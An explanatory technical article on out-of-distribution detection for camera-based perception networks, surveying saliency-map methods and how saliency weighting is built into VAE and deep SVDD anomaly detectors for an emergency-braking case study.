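# Saliency maps in out-of-distribution detection for neural perception networks

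## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what would make one more robust?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. It is important for perception networks, which are neural networks that turn sensor readings, usually camera images, into information a machine can act on. A perception network may name the object in a picture (classification), draw a box around each pedestrian and car (object detection), or output a single number, such as the distance to the car ahead or a steering angle. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. For example, heavy rain is out-of-distribution for a network whose training images show mostly dry roads, and a deer is out-of-distribution for one whose training images show only road users.

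An out-of-distribution detector is a second program that runs beside the perception network (the "monitored network") and flags unfamiliar inputs. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to make these detectors more reliable with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the monitored network's output. Most direct tests of this approach are small driving studies.

### Why a perception network can be confidently wrong

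Most classifiers end in a function called softmax. The network computes a raw score for each class, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. People read the largest result as the network's confidence. With four classes and raw scores of 8, 2, 2 and 2, the first class gets more than 99%. Because the results must add up to 1 over the classes in the training data, the network cannot answer "none of these". For example, a network trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists may label a deer a car with high confidence (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*).

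A more basic cause of detector failure is that training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its own classes, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network that sorts cats from dogs has no reason to learn features that separate either from airplanes, so if an airplane happens to share a feature with cats, the network will represent it much like a cat. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its representations of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a detector that measured distances between representations did barely better than chance.

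Networks that output a distance or a steering angle often give no measure of confidence. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller braked accordingly. They trained the network on 8,160 images with rain set between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100, and its average error was 0.56 m on test images from the same range. In one run the rain rose past 20, the error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the one in front. The rain changed the images but not the road's grip, so the perception error caused the crash.

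### From score to alarm

A detector reduces each input to one number, the anomaly score, which should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the wider system falls back on something safer than the network's output. Cai and Koutsoukos suggest switching to another controller or to a human. The right fallback depends on what went wrong. For example, in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note that when an object belongs to none of the network's classes, the fallback cannot rely on the same network for a better answer.

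Much of the work on saliency maps starts from two detectors that use only the image and ignore the monitored network altogether. One is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks placed back to back. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over short lists of numbers, and the decoder turns a sample from that distribution into a full-size copy $\hat{x}$. Training favours copies close to the originals, while a second term in the objective keeps the Gaussians near a standard one. The anomaly score is the squared difference between image and copy, added up over all pixels:

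$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

If a picture has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and its copy has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the score is the sum of the squared differences, 0 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A VAE trained on pictures of nearly dry roads copies similar pictures well but copies pictures of heavy rain badly, so heavy rain raises the score.

The other is deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Their complaint about autoencoders was that the training goal is compression, with anomaly detection as a by-product, and that nobody can easily say how much compression is right. With none, the autoencoder copies everything perfectly, anomalies included. With compression down to a single value, the best it can do is return an average image. Deep SVDD instead trains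 a network $\phi$ with weights $W$ to send every familiar image close to one fixed point $c$:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell} \rVert_F^2$$

The second sum penalises large weights. After training, the anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, $\lVert \phi(x; W^*) - c \rVert^2$. If training could also change $c$, the objective could reach its minimum with all weights at zero, which would map every image to the same point and make the detector useless. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix $c$ in advance as the mean of the network's initial outputs on some training images. They also leave out bias terms (constant offsets), which would let the network map every image to the same point even with $c$ fixed.

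A raw score of 0.10 is hard to interpret without knowing what scores familiar images usually get. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore use conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new score among scores from a held-out calibration set, here 2,040 images. The p-value of a new image is the fraction of calibration images that score at least as high. If 20 of the 2,040 do, the p-value is about 0.01. Raising an alarm at every p-value below 0.01 would flag at most roughly 1% of familiar images, regardless of which score is used. At a 1% rate, a camera running at 20 frames per second would still produce a false alarm about every five seconds.

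So they pool several p-values $p_1, \dots, p_N$ into one quantity, called a martingale:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_k^{\,\epsilon - 1} \, d\epsilon$$

It grows large only when many of the p-values are small. Ten p-values of 1 give 1/11, and ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. The VAE version draws $N$ copies of each frame, pools their p-values, and accumulates the results across frames until the running total crosses a threshold. Deep SVDD cannot generate copies, so that version pools the p-values of the last $N$ frames. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so the p-values are not independent. The 1% guarantee therefore no longer applies to the final alarm, and the thresholds are set by trial and error. Pooling also takes time. Deep SVDD took about 2 ms per frame and the VAE with ten copies about 37 ms. With twenty copies the VAE needed 75 ms, more than the 50 ms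 between frames.

Another family of detectors reads the monitored network's own output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the simplest in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It raises an alarm when the maximum softmax probability is low. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) improved on it in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* by dividing the raw scores by a large constant and nudging each image slightly in the direction that raises its top probability. The nudge tends to raise that probability more for familiar images. Neither method needs retraining, which explains much of their appeal. Li and colleagues object that a low top probability reflects doubt about which label fits, not whether the image comes from somewhere new. A photograph of several known objects is familiar and still produces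 doubt, while the deer produces none.

They also tested generative models, the broad family that includes the VAE. A model that fitted the familiar data better was often no better, and sometimes worse, at detecting unfamiliar data. These experiments used other kinds of generative model, so they apply to the VAE's reconstruction error only by analogy, but they are a reason not to expect a bigger VAE to solve the problem.

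### Counting the errors

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags an in-distribution input, and it misses a detection when it fails to flag an out-of-distribution one. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 braking episodes. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of them and went outside it in the other 92. At one setting, the VAE detector raised an alarm in 2 of the 108, a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, and missed none of the 92, a missed-detection rate of 0%.

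Detection delay is the number of frames between the start of the anomaly and the alarm. If the rain passes 20 at frame 40 and the alarm comes at frame 58, the delay is 18 frames. At 20 frames per second, that is 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 22.5 m. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. With five copies per frame, a higher threshold removed the VAE's two false alarms but lengthened its average delay from 17.9 to 19.8 frames. Deep SVDD's average delay was as low as 13.3 frames at a setting with no false alarms or missed anomalies.

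These results are very good, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for short delays, apparently on the same 200 episodes, and the only anomaly they tested was steadily increasing rain. With zero misses in 92 runs, the true miss rate could still be around 3%.

Image-classification papers usually report two other measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one, so it needs no threshold. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4 and three unfamiliar ones score 3, 5 and 6. The unfamiliar image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

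FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to recognise 95% of the positive inputs. Liang and colleagues treat familiar images as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that pass without an alarm. If the threshold lets 95 of 100 familiar images and 120 of 200 unfamiliar images pass, FPR95 is 60%. A false positive here is a missed detection, whereas in the driving tables of Cai and Koutsoukos it is a false alarm.

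AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using images from another dataset as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 95.3%, which makes the problem look nearly solved, but the FPR95 was 34.7%, so the detector accepted about a third of the unfamiliar images as familiar. Their own method cut the FPR95 to 4.3%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, Li and colleagues found that scores based on the network's output had an average FPR95 above 60% across 14 models.

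### Three things that "robust" can mean

In one sense, a detector is robust if it raises no alarm when an input has changed in harmless ways. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step and found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at the first step and 37.9% at the last. If a detector flagged every image at the first step, about four alarms in five would be needless, because the classifier still labels those images correctly. There is also no principled way to choose the brightness at which images become out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor's job is to catch the network's mistakes, including mistakes on familiar images, and that researchers should grade it on that. Out-of-distribution inputs did not always cause failures in the driving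 work either. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detectors on 105 simulated drives past black lines painted on the road to mislead a steering network. The detectors flagged all 105, but only 69 ended in a crash.

"Robust" can also mean performing steadily across different kinds of shift. A covariate shift changes how things look but not the correct answer, as rain, blur or a dirty lens does. Novelty is the appearance of an object that belongs to none of the network's classes. (Li and colleagues call this semantic shift, but Ferreira and colleagues use that term only for known objects in unusual forms, such as an overturned truck.) A detector tuned on one kind of shift, such as rain, may work poorly on others. When Li and colleagues selected the internal features that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images, detection improved on that set but got markedly worse on two others.

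The last meaning of "robust" is resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to make the network fail, and possibly to evade the detector too. The painted lines targeted only the steering network, so that test doesn't show how a detector would perform under direct attack.

Saliency maps were introduced to this field mainly to reduce needless alarms. In one of the braking runs, with rain inside the training range, the car passed a speed-limit sign. The VAE reconstructed the sign poorly, so the p-values dropped and the martingale rose until the sign was out of view, although the sign had no bearing on the distance to the car ahead. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) discusses this case again and concludes that a detector that treats all pixels alike will react to changes that the monitored network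 does not use. A saliency map of that network might show which changes matter.

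## How is a saliency map computed?

The simplest saliency map is a grid of gradients. The gradient of a network's output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises a distance estimate by 0.02 m, the gradient at that pixel is 2. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes the gradients for every pixel at once by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used backpropagation to map which pixels affect a classifier's score for a given class. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the paper's method keeps the largest absolute value.

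### Where the gradient misleads

A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a network adds two inputs and caps the result at 1:

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

At $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$ the sum is 2, so the output is 1. A small change to either input keeps the sum above 1 and the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. The saliency map is blank even though the inputs produced the output, which would have been 0 if both inputs were zero.

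Researchers call this saturation. A mild form can occur in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking system, whose distance network ends in a sigmoid. This function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so gradients shrink when the distance estimate is close to either limit. The whole map dims evenly, so rescaling it corrects the problem. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can blank out one part of an image and leave another part bright.

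Gradients are also noisy, which makes the resulting maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image in small steps towards a copy that people could not distinguish from the original, and found that the gradient at one pixel changed sharply from step to step. These networks are usually built with ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. The output is therefore made of many flat facets, and its slope can jump from one facet to the next. Smilkov and colleagues could not say whether the speckle is an artefact or accurately reflects how the network decides.

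### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a blank reference input, the baseline, and the real one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of pixel $i$ in image $x$, relative to a baseline $x'$, as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

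As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real image. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value.

With a baseline of zero for both inputs in the example above, the inputs at stage $\alpha$ are $1.5\alpha$ and $0.5\alpha$, and their sum is $2\alpha$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, because the sum is below 1, and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, so $a$ gets 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and $b$ gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two attributions add up to 1, the whole output.

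They always add up in this way, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness also lets us check the arithmetic. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points. With $m = 5$, the example gives 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. With $m = 25$, it gives 0.72 and 0.24, which add up to 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, and they advise adding points until it matches.

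Integrated gradients fade the image in along a straight line from the baseline, but other routes would divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single route that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles. Their proof does not cover methods that average over several routes, which can give different answers. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order of adding the inputs, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". A later review of such proofs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set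 fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The baseline matters more in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and scores near zero, which for an object classifier can be a black image. But any pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the network depends on it. If the baseline in the example were $a = 0$, $b = 0.5$, then $a$ would get 0.5 and $b$ would get 0. With a black baseline, the black parts of a car are missing from the map even if the network recognised the car by them. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) found in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* that a grey baseline has the opposite fault, highlighting very bright and very dark pixels whether or not they matter.

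### I-GOS

Qi and colleagues proposed a different method, I-GOS (integrated-gradients optimised saliency), which searches for a mask that hides as little of the image as possible while lowering the network's score as much as possible. It uses integrated gradients only to guide this search and does not output them.

The mask $M$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A 1 keeps the pixel, a 0 replaces it with the same pixel from a heavily blurred copy $\tilde{x}$, and values in between blend the two:

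$$\Phi(x, M) = x \odot M + \tilde{x} \odot (1 - M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search looks for

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; f_c\big(\Phi(x, M)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \, \mathrm{TV}(M)$$

The first term is the network's score for class $c$ on the masked image. The second measures how much of the image the mask hides, which penalises blurring everything. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth patches over scattered dots. Influential pixels end up with mask values near 0, so the saliency map is in effect $1 - M$.

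An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi minimised the same objective by following ordinary gradients, but it needed hundreds of steps and could get stuck. For example, suppose the search on the capped sum starts with nothing hidden, uses zeros as the replacement values, and has a penalty of 0.4 per unit hidden. The score's gradient is zero at the start, so only the penalty affects the search. Since the penalty favours hiding nothing, the search doesn't move. I-GOS instead averages the gradients at about 20 masks spaced evenly between the current mask and the all-zero mask. That average is about 0.75 for $a$ and 0.25 for $b$. Subtracting the penalty of 0.4 leaves a net pull of 0.35 towards hiding $a$, while $b$ stays visible for now.

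Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the averaged gradient of the score, adding different random noise to the image at each of the 20 points.
2. Add the ordinary gradients of the two penalties.
3. Try a large step in the direction that lowers the total, and shrink it until the objective falls by enough.
4. Clip the mask back to the range from 0 to 1.

The search took 13 rounds on average. Because of the penalties, the mask values do not add up to the output, so the method lacks the completeness property. The penalties also make the mask depend on the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

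Qi and colleagues compared methods using two tests. Deletion blurs the pixels in order of saliency and tracks how fast the predicted probability falls, so a low score is good. Insertion starts from the blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a high score is good. On 5,000 ImageNet images and a standard classifier (ResNet50), integrated gradients scored 0.091 on deletion and 0.292 on insertion, while I-GOS scored 0.042 and 0.585. The insertion result is better evidence for I-GOS, which optimises nearly the same quantity that deletion measures. A mask can also score well on deletion by acting as an adversarial perturbation, a small change that makes the network fail without altering anything relevant, but such a mask does badly on insertion. Removing the total-variation penalty lowered the insertion score on another classifier (VGG19) from 0.52 to 0.37 but barely changed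 the deletion score. Qi and colleagues also warn that the search tends to fail when the network's confidence is very low or its answer is wrong, which is a serious limitation for a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

A successor, iGOS++, raised insertion scores further, from 59% to 72% at full resolution, according to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021).

### SmoothGrad

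SmoothGrad addresses the speckle. It adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this $n$ times with fresh noise, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} S(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $S$ is the plain gradient map, although any gradient-based map, including integrated gradients, would also work. Averaging cancels out sharp swings in the gradient and keeps influences that persist across the noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best and that more than 50 samples made little visible difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) settles on similar values, 5% to 20% and about 50 samples. Both judged the settings by eye.

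Averaging the gradients at nearby inputs does little to fix saturation. In the capped sum, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each input brings the total below 1 in only about 2 of 10,000 draws, so the averaged gradient is still practically zero.

### VisualBackProp

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, needed a map that could keep up with a moving car. Their monitored network was convolutional: each of its early layers slides small filters over the output of the layer before and produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, that record where each filter responded. Deeper layers have coarser grids but, by their reasoning, contain less that is irrelevant to the output. VisualBackProp combines the deep layers' selectivity with the shallow layers' detail:

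1. Average the feature maps of each layer, after the ReLU, into a single grid $A_l$.
2. Take the grid of the deepest convolutional layer, $A_L$, and enlarge it to the size of the grid before it.
3. Multiply the two grids position by position.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next shallower grid, and continue back to the size of the image.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

In symbols, with $\mathrm{up}$ for the enlargement,

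$$m_L = A_L, \qquad m_l = \mathrm{up}(m_{l+1}) \odot A_l$$

Suppose a shallow layer has the averaged grid (3, 1, 1, 4) and the deep layer has (0, 2). Enlarging the deep grid gives (0, 0, 2, 2), multiplying the two grids gives (0, 0, 2, 8), and rescaling gives (0, 0, 0.25, 1). The shallow layer responded strongly at the first position, but the map is zero there because the deep layer's value is zero.

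VisualBackProp uses neither gradients nor the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutions and turn the features into a steering angle or a distance. The steering network of Bojarski and colleagues had three such layers, and the distance network of Cai and Koutsoukos has four, counting the output layer. Setting all the weights in those layers to zero would make the steering command the same for every image but leave the VisualBackProp map unchanged. The map therefore shows what the convolutional layers respond to and only approximates influence on the output. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), which applied the method to a driving model, includes the same caveat.

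Bojarski and colleagues give a theoretical argument for VisualBackProp. They define a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer as a sum over all paths through the network, where each path multiplies the weights along it by a factor for how much signal gets through each neuron. They prove that VisualBackProp computes a similar sum without the weights. They argue that the difference should be minor when the filters are small, but they give no bound on it. Their argument also doesn't cover any layers after the last convolutional one.

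The approximation looked reasonable in their tests, although no numerical score supports this. They trained steering networks on 190,000 frames of real driving and inspected the maps on held-out frames. The maps mostly highlighted lane markings and not horizontal lines on the road, which are irrelevant to steering, but in one example the map highlighted other cars instead of the lane.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

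Grad-CAM also starts from feature maps but does use gradients. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed it for any output that a convolutional network can compute. For each feature map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer, it averages the gradient of the output $y$ over all $Z$ positions to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

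The fully connected layers affect a Grad-CAM map because the gradients pass through them. The map is only as fine as the last convolutional layer, which has 7 × 7 cells in the ResNet50 that Qi and colleagues tested. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents Grad-CAM as the remedy for noisy pixel-level gradients.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value itself and hands it back through the network in shares. If $z_{jk}$ is what neuron $j$ contributed to neuron $k$ in the next layer, then $j$ receives

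$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} \, R_k$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so a neuron with a relevance of 2 and incoming contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner et al., 2021) explains that the shares add up to the output at every layer when the network has no bias terms. In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. This result tends to be noisy, so practitioners use variants that favour positive contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

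### From class scores to distances and steering angles

Most of these methods were developed for classifiers, where support for a label such as "cat" has a natural reference point, the score at which the network would stop choosing that label. Regression outputs such as a distance or a steering angle have no such point. Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900, so the price is 1,100. If the price is explained relative to zero, both bidders get about half the credit. If it is explained relative to a reserve price of 1,000, only the first bidder matters. The researchers therefore want users to choose a reference value, for instance by asking why the estimate is 30 m and not 40 m, and they advise against applying classifier methods to regression unchanged.

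Using a black image as the baseline for integrated gradients is also arbitrary. If a distance network outputs 30 m for a road scene and 55 m for a black image, the attributions add up to −25 m, and the map explains the difference from that 55 m. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in weather models, where an average state used as the baseline may never occur.

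Signs also need care in regression, where a patch that shortens the distance estimate is as influential as one that lengthens it. The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM discards one of the two directions, as do LRP rules that pass on only positive contributions. A detector that needs only the size of the influence can take absolute values instead, but the methods may still disagree. Higgs and colleagues compared maps on a small network that predicts a three-variable chaotic system. The signed results of plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with those of LRP and of gradient multiplied by input (between −0.08 and 0.02), and the correlation reached only 0.35 when they ignored the signs. The network took three inputs rather than images, so these figures may not carry over to cameras. The reason for the disagreement does carry over: a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, while the other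 two methods measure contributions relative to a reference.

For I-GOS, Cai and Koutsoukos replace the class score with the size of the change in the predicted value, so the mask has to move the distance estimate as far as possible in either direction. This is easy to implement but weakens the justification for the method. Integrated gradients guide the search well in classification because a fully blurred image is known to score close to the minimum. But nobody knows in advance what distance a network will output for a blurred road, and it may be close to the original estimate. VisualBackProp needs no change because it doesn't use the output.

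Object detectors output both class scores and box coordinates. In *ODSmoothGrad*, Gwon and Howell compute five maps for each detected object, one for the class score and one for each of the four box coordinates. The map for the left edge of a dog's box tends to highlight the left side of the dog.

Maps from different images must be on a common scale before a detector can use them as weights. Cai and Koutsoukos reduce the I-GOS map to one number per pixel and divide each map by its total. Every frame then has the same total weight, so the map shows where the influence lies but not how strong it was overall. Outliers can distort these weights. In a map of 10,000 pixels where one has the value 10,000 and the rest have 1, that one pixel gets about half the total weight. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile to make their pictures readable, and the same cap would solve this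 problem.

### What a map costs

The computation needed for a saliency map can be measured in forward passes (image in, prediction out) and backward passes (gradients from the output to the input). The monitored network already performs one forward pass per image.

| Method | Passes per image, including the prediction itself | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | every pixel |
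| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | about 50 forward, 50 backward | every pixel |
| Integrated gradients | 20–300 forward, 20–300 backward | every pixel |
| I-GOS | about 260 forward and 260 backward, plus forward passes to choose step sizes | adjustable |
| VisualBackProp | 1 forward, plus a light sweep over stored feature maps | every pixel, from coarser grids |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward as far as the last convolutional layer | coarse |
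| LRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | every pixel |

I-GOS uses 13 rounds of 20 gradients each. In tests by Qi and colleagues on a single graphics card, it took about 6 seconds per image at full resolution, compared with 17 seconds for the earlier mask method and under a second for integrated gradients. Driving networks can be much smaller than the classifier in that test, and Cai and Koutsoukos consider I-GOS fast enough for real-time use on theirs. VisualBackProp is much faster than I-GOS. Bojarski and colleagues measured 2.0 ms per map, compared with 24.6 ms for LRP on the same hardware.

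Running noisy copies or intermediate images as one batch reduces latency but not computation. If one forward and backward pass takes 1 ms, SmoothGrad takes 50 ms to run 50 samples one after another, which is the entire interval between frames at 20 frames per second. Gwon and Howell average over only 20 noisy copies, but they compute five maps per object, so each object requires 100 backward passes.

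*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), a more recent approach, moves most of the computation into training. It trains a second network to produce the map directly, rewarding it for good deletion and insertion scores on the classifier it explains. After training, a map takes one forward pass of the second network, with a few optional gradient steps to refine it. The method is designed for classifiers, so a steering or distance network would need a different training objective. Because the second network learns from a fixed set of images, its maps may become unreliable on the unfamiliar inputs that a detector is supposed to catch.

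## How can a saliency map be built into an anomaly detector?

The most direct way is to weight each pixel's contribution to the anomaly score by its influence on the monitored network's output. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) did this for both of their existing detectors, a VAE and Deep SVDD. The VAE's score is a sum over pixels, so they multiplied each term by its saliency. Deep SVDD gives one distance for the whole image, with no separate terms to weight, so they applied the map to the image before passing it to the detector.

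### Weighting the VAE's reconstruction error

Take an image with $H$ rows, $W$ columns and $C$ colour channels. Let $s_{h,w}$ be the saliency of the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$, after dividing the map by its total so that the weights add up to 1. The anomaly score, written $A$ here because $s$ now stands for saliency, is

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{HWC} \sum_{h,w,c} s_{h,w}\,(x_{h,w,c} - \hat{x}_{h,w,c})^2$$

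The three colour channels of a pixel share one weight. Dividing by $HWC$ scales every score by the same factor, which doesn't change how images rank, so the example below omits the division.

The example is based on the speed-limit sign that disturbed the VAE in one of the braking runs. Its numbers are invented, and each region stands for a single pixel.

| Region | Squared error | Saliency | Product |
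|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Traffic sign | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.0040 |
| Road | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.0080 |
| Car ahead | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.0110 |
| Total | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.0234 |

The sign accounts for 0.40 of the score of 0.45 (89%) without weights, but only 0.0040 of 0.0234 (17%) with them. Whether the frame triggers an alarm depends on how far it stands out from ordinary frames. If the VAE had copied the sign as well as the road, with an error of 0.02, the plain score would have been 0.07 and the weighted score 0.0196. The badly copied sign therefore multiplies the plain score by more than six but raises the weighted score by only 19%.

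Swapping the errors of the sign and the car, so that the VAE copies the sign well and the car badly, leaves the plain score at 0.45. The plain detector therefore cannot distinguish this frame from the previous one. The weighted score rises to 0.2286, almost ten times its previous value.

The benefit disappears quickly if the map is slightly wrong. With a saliency of 0.10 for the sign and 0.46 for the car, the sign's share of the weighted score rises back to 69% because its error is so large. Too little saliency is more dangerous than too much, because the weighting hides real hazards in any region that the network wrongly ignores.

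Before driving, the method prepares the detector as follows:

1. Shuffle the images and split them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train both the monitored network and the VAE on the training set. The VAE learns from plain images, without weights.
3. For each calibration image, compute the monitored network's saliency map, generate one copy with the VAE, and work out the weighted score.
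4. Sort these scores and store them.

During driving, it repeats these steps for every frame:

1. Compute the saliency map once.
2. Generate $N$ copies of the frame with the VAE and give each a weighted score, using the same map for all of them.
3. Compare each score with the stored ones to get $N$ p-values.
4. Pool the p-values into a martingale and update a running total.
5. Raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

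Because the VAE trains on plain images, Cai and Koutsoukos could use one trained VAE both with and without saliency maps. The drawback is that it learns to reconstruct the sky as accurately as the car ahead, although the sky has little effect on the score.

The calibration scores need the same weighting as the scores they are compared with. The camera images here are 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, so a perfectly even map makes the weighted score about 7.5 billion times smaller than the plain sum of squared errors. If the calibration scores were unweighted, every weighted score would fall below them, all p-values would equal 1, and the detector would never raise an alarm, even in heavy rain.

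Saliency weighting also makes the monitored network part of the scoring rule. Conformal prediction requires a fixed rule that has not been fitted to the calibration images, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. The calibration images must therefore be absent from the monitored network's training data as well as the VAE's, and all the calibration scores must be recomputed whenever the monitored network is retrained.

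### Masking the image for deep SVDD

For deep SVDD, Cai and Koutsoukos multiply each pixel by its saliency and measure how far the network places the result from the centre:

$$\tilde{x}_{h,w,c} = s_{h,w}\, x_{h,w,c}, \qquad A(x) = \lVert \phi(\tilde{x}; W^*) - c \rVert^2$$

A network trained on ordinary images would classify every masked image as anomalous, so this version must be trained separately. For the braking system, this requires computing maps for all 10,200 training and calibration images and training a new deep SVDD network on the masked images. The weighted VAE needs maps only for the 2,040 calibration images. During driving, the method computes a map for each frame, masks the frame, and calculates one score and one p-value.

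Masking multiplies each pixel's brightness by its saliency, which has a different effect from weighting errors by saliency. A pixel with brightness 0.8 and saliency 0.5 becomes 0.4, and so does a pixel with brightness 0.4 and saliency 1. Black pixels, such as those of a black car, stay black whatever their saliency. The detector therefore cannot distinguish a dark region with high saliency from a brighter one with lower saliency.

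The map's shape also affects the masked image's score. If the frame were an even grey, the masked image would be a dimmed copy of the map. A familiar road can therefore score high because the monitored network relied on an unusual part of it. The weighted VAE's score cannot rise because of the map alone, since a perfect reconstruction scores zero for any map.

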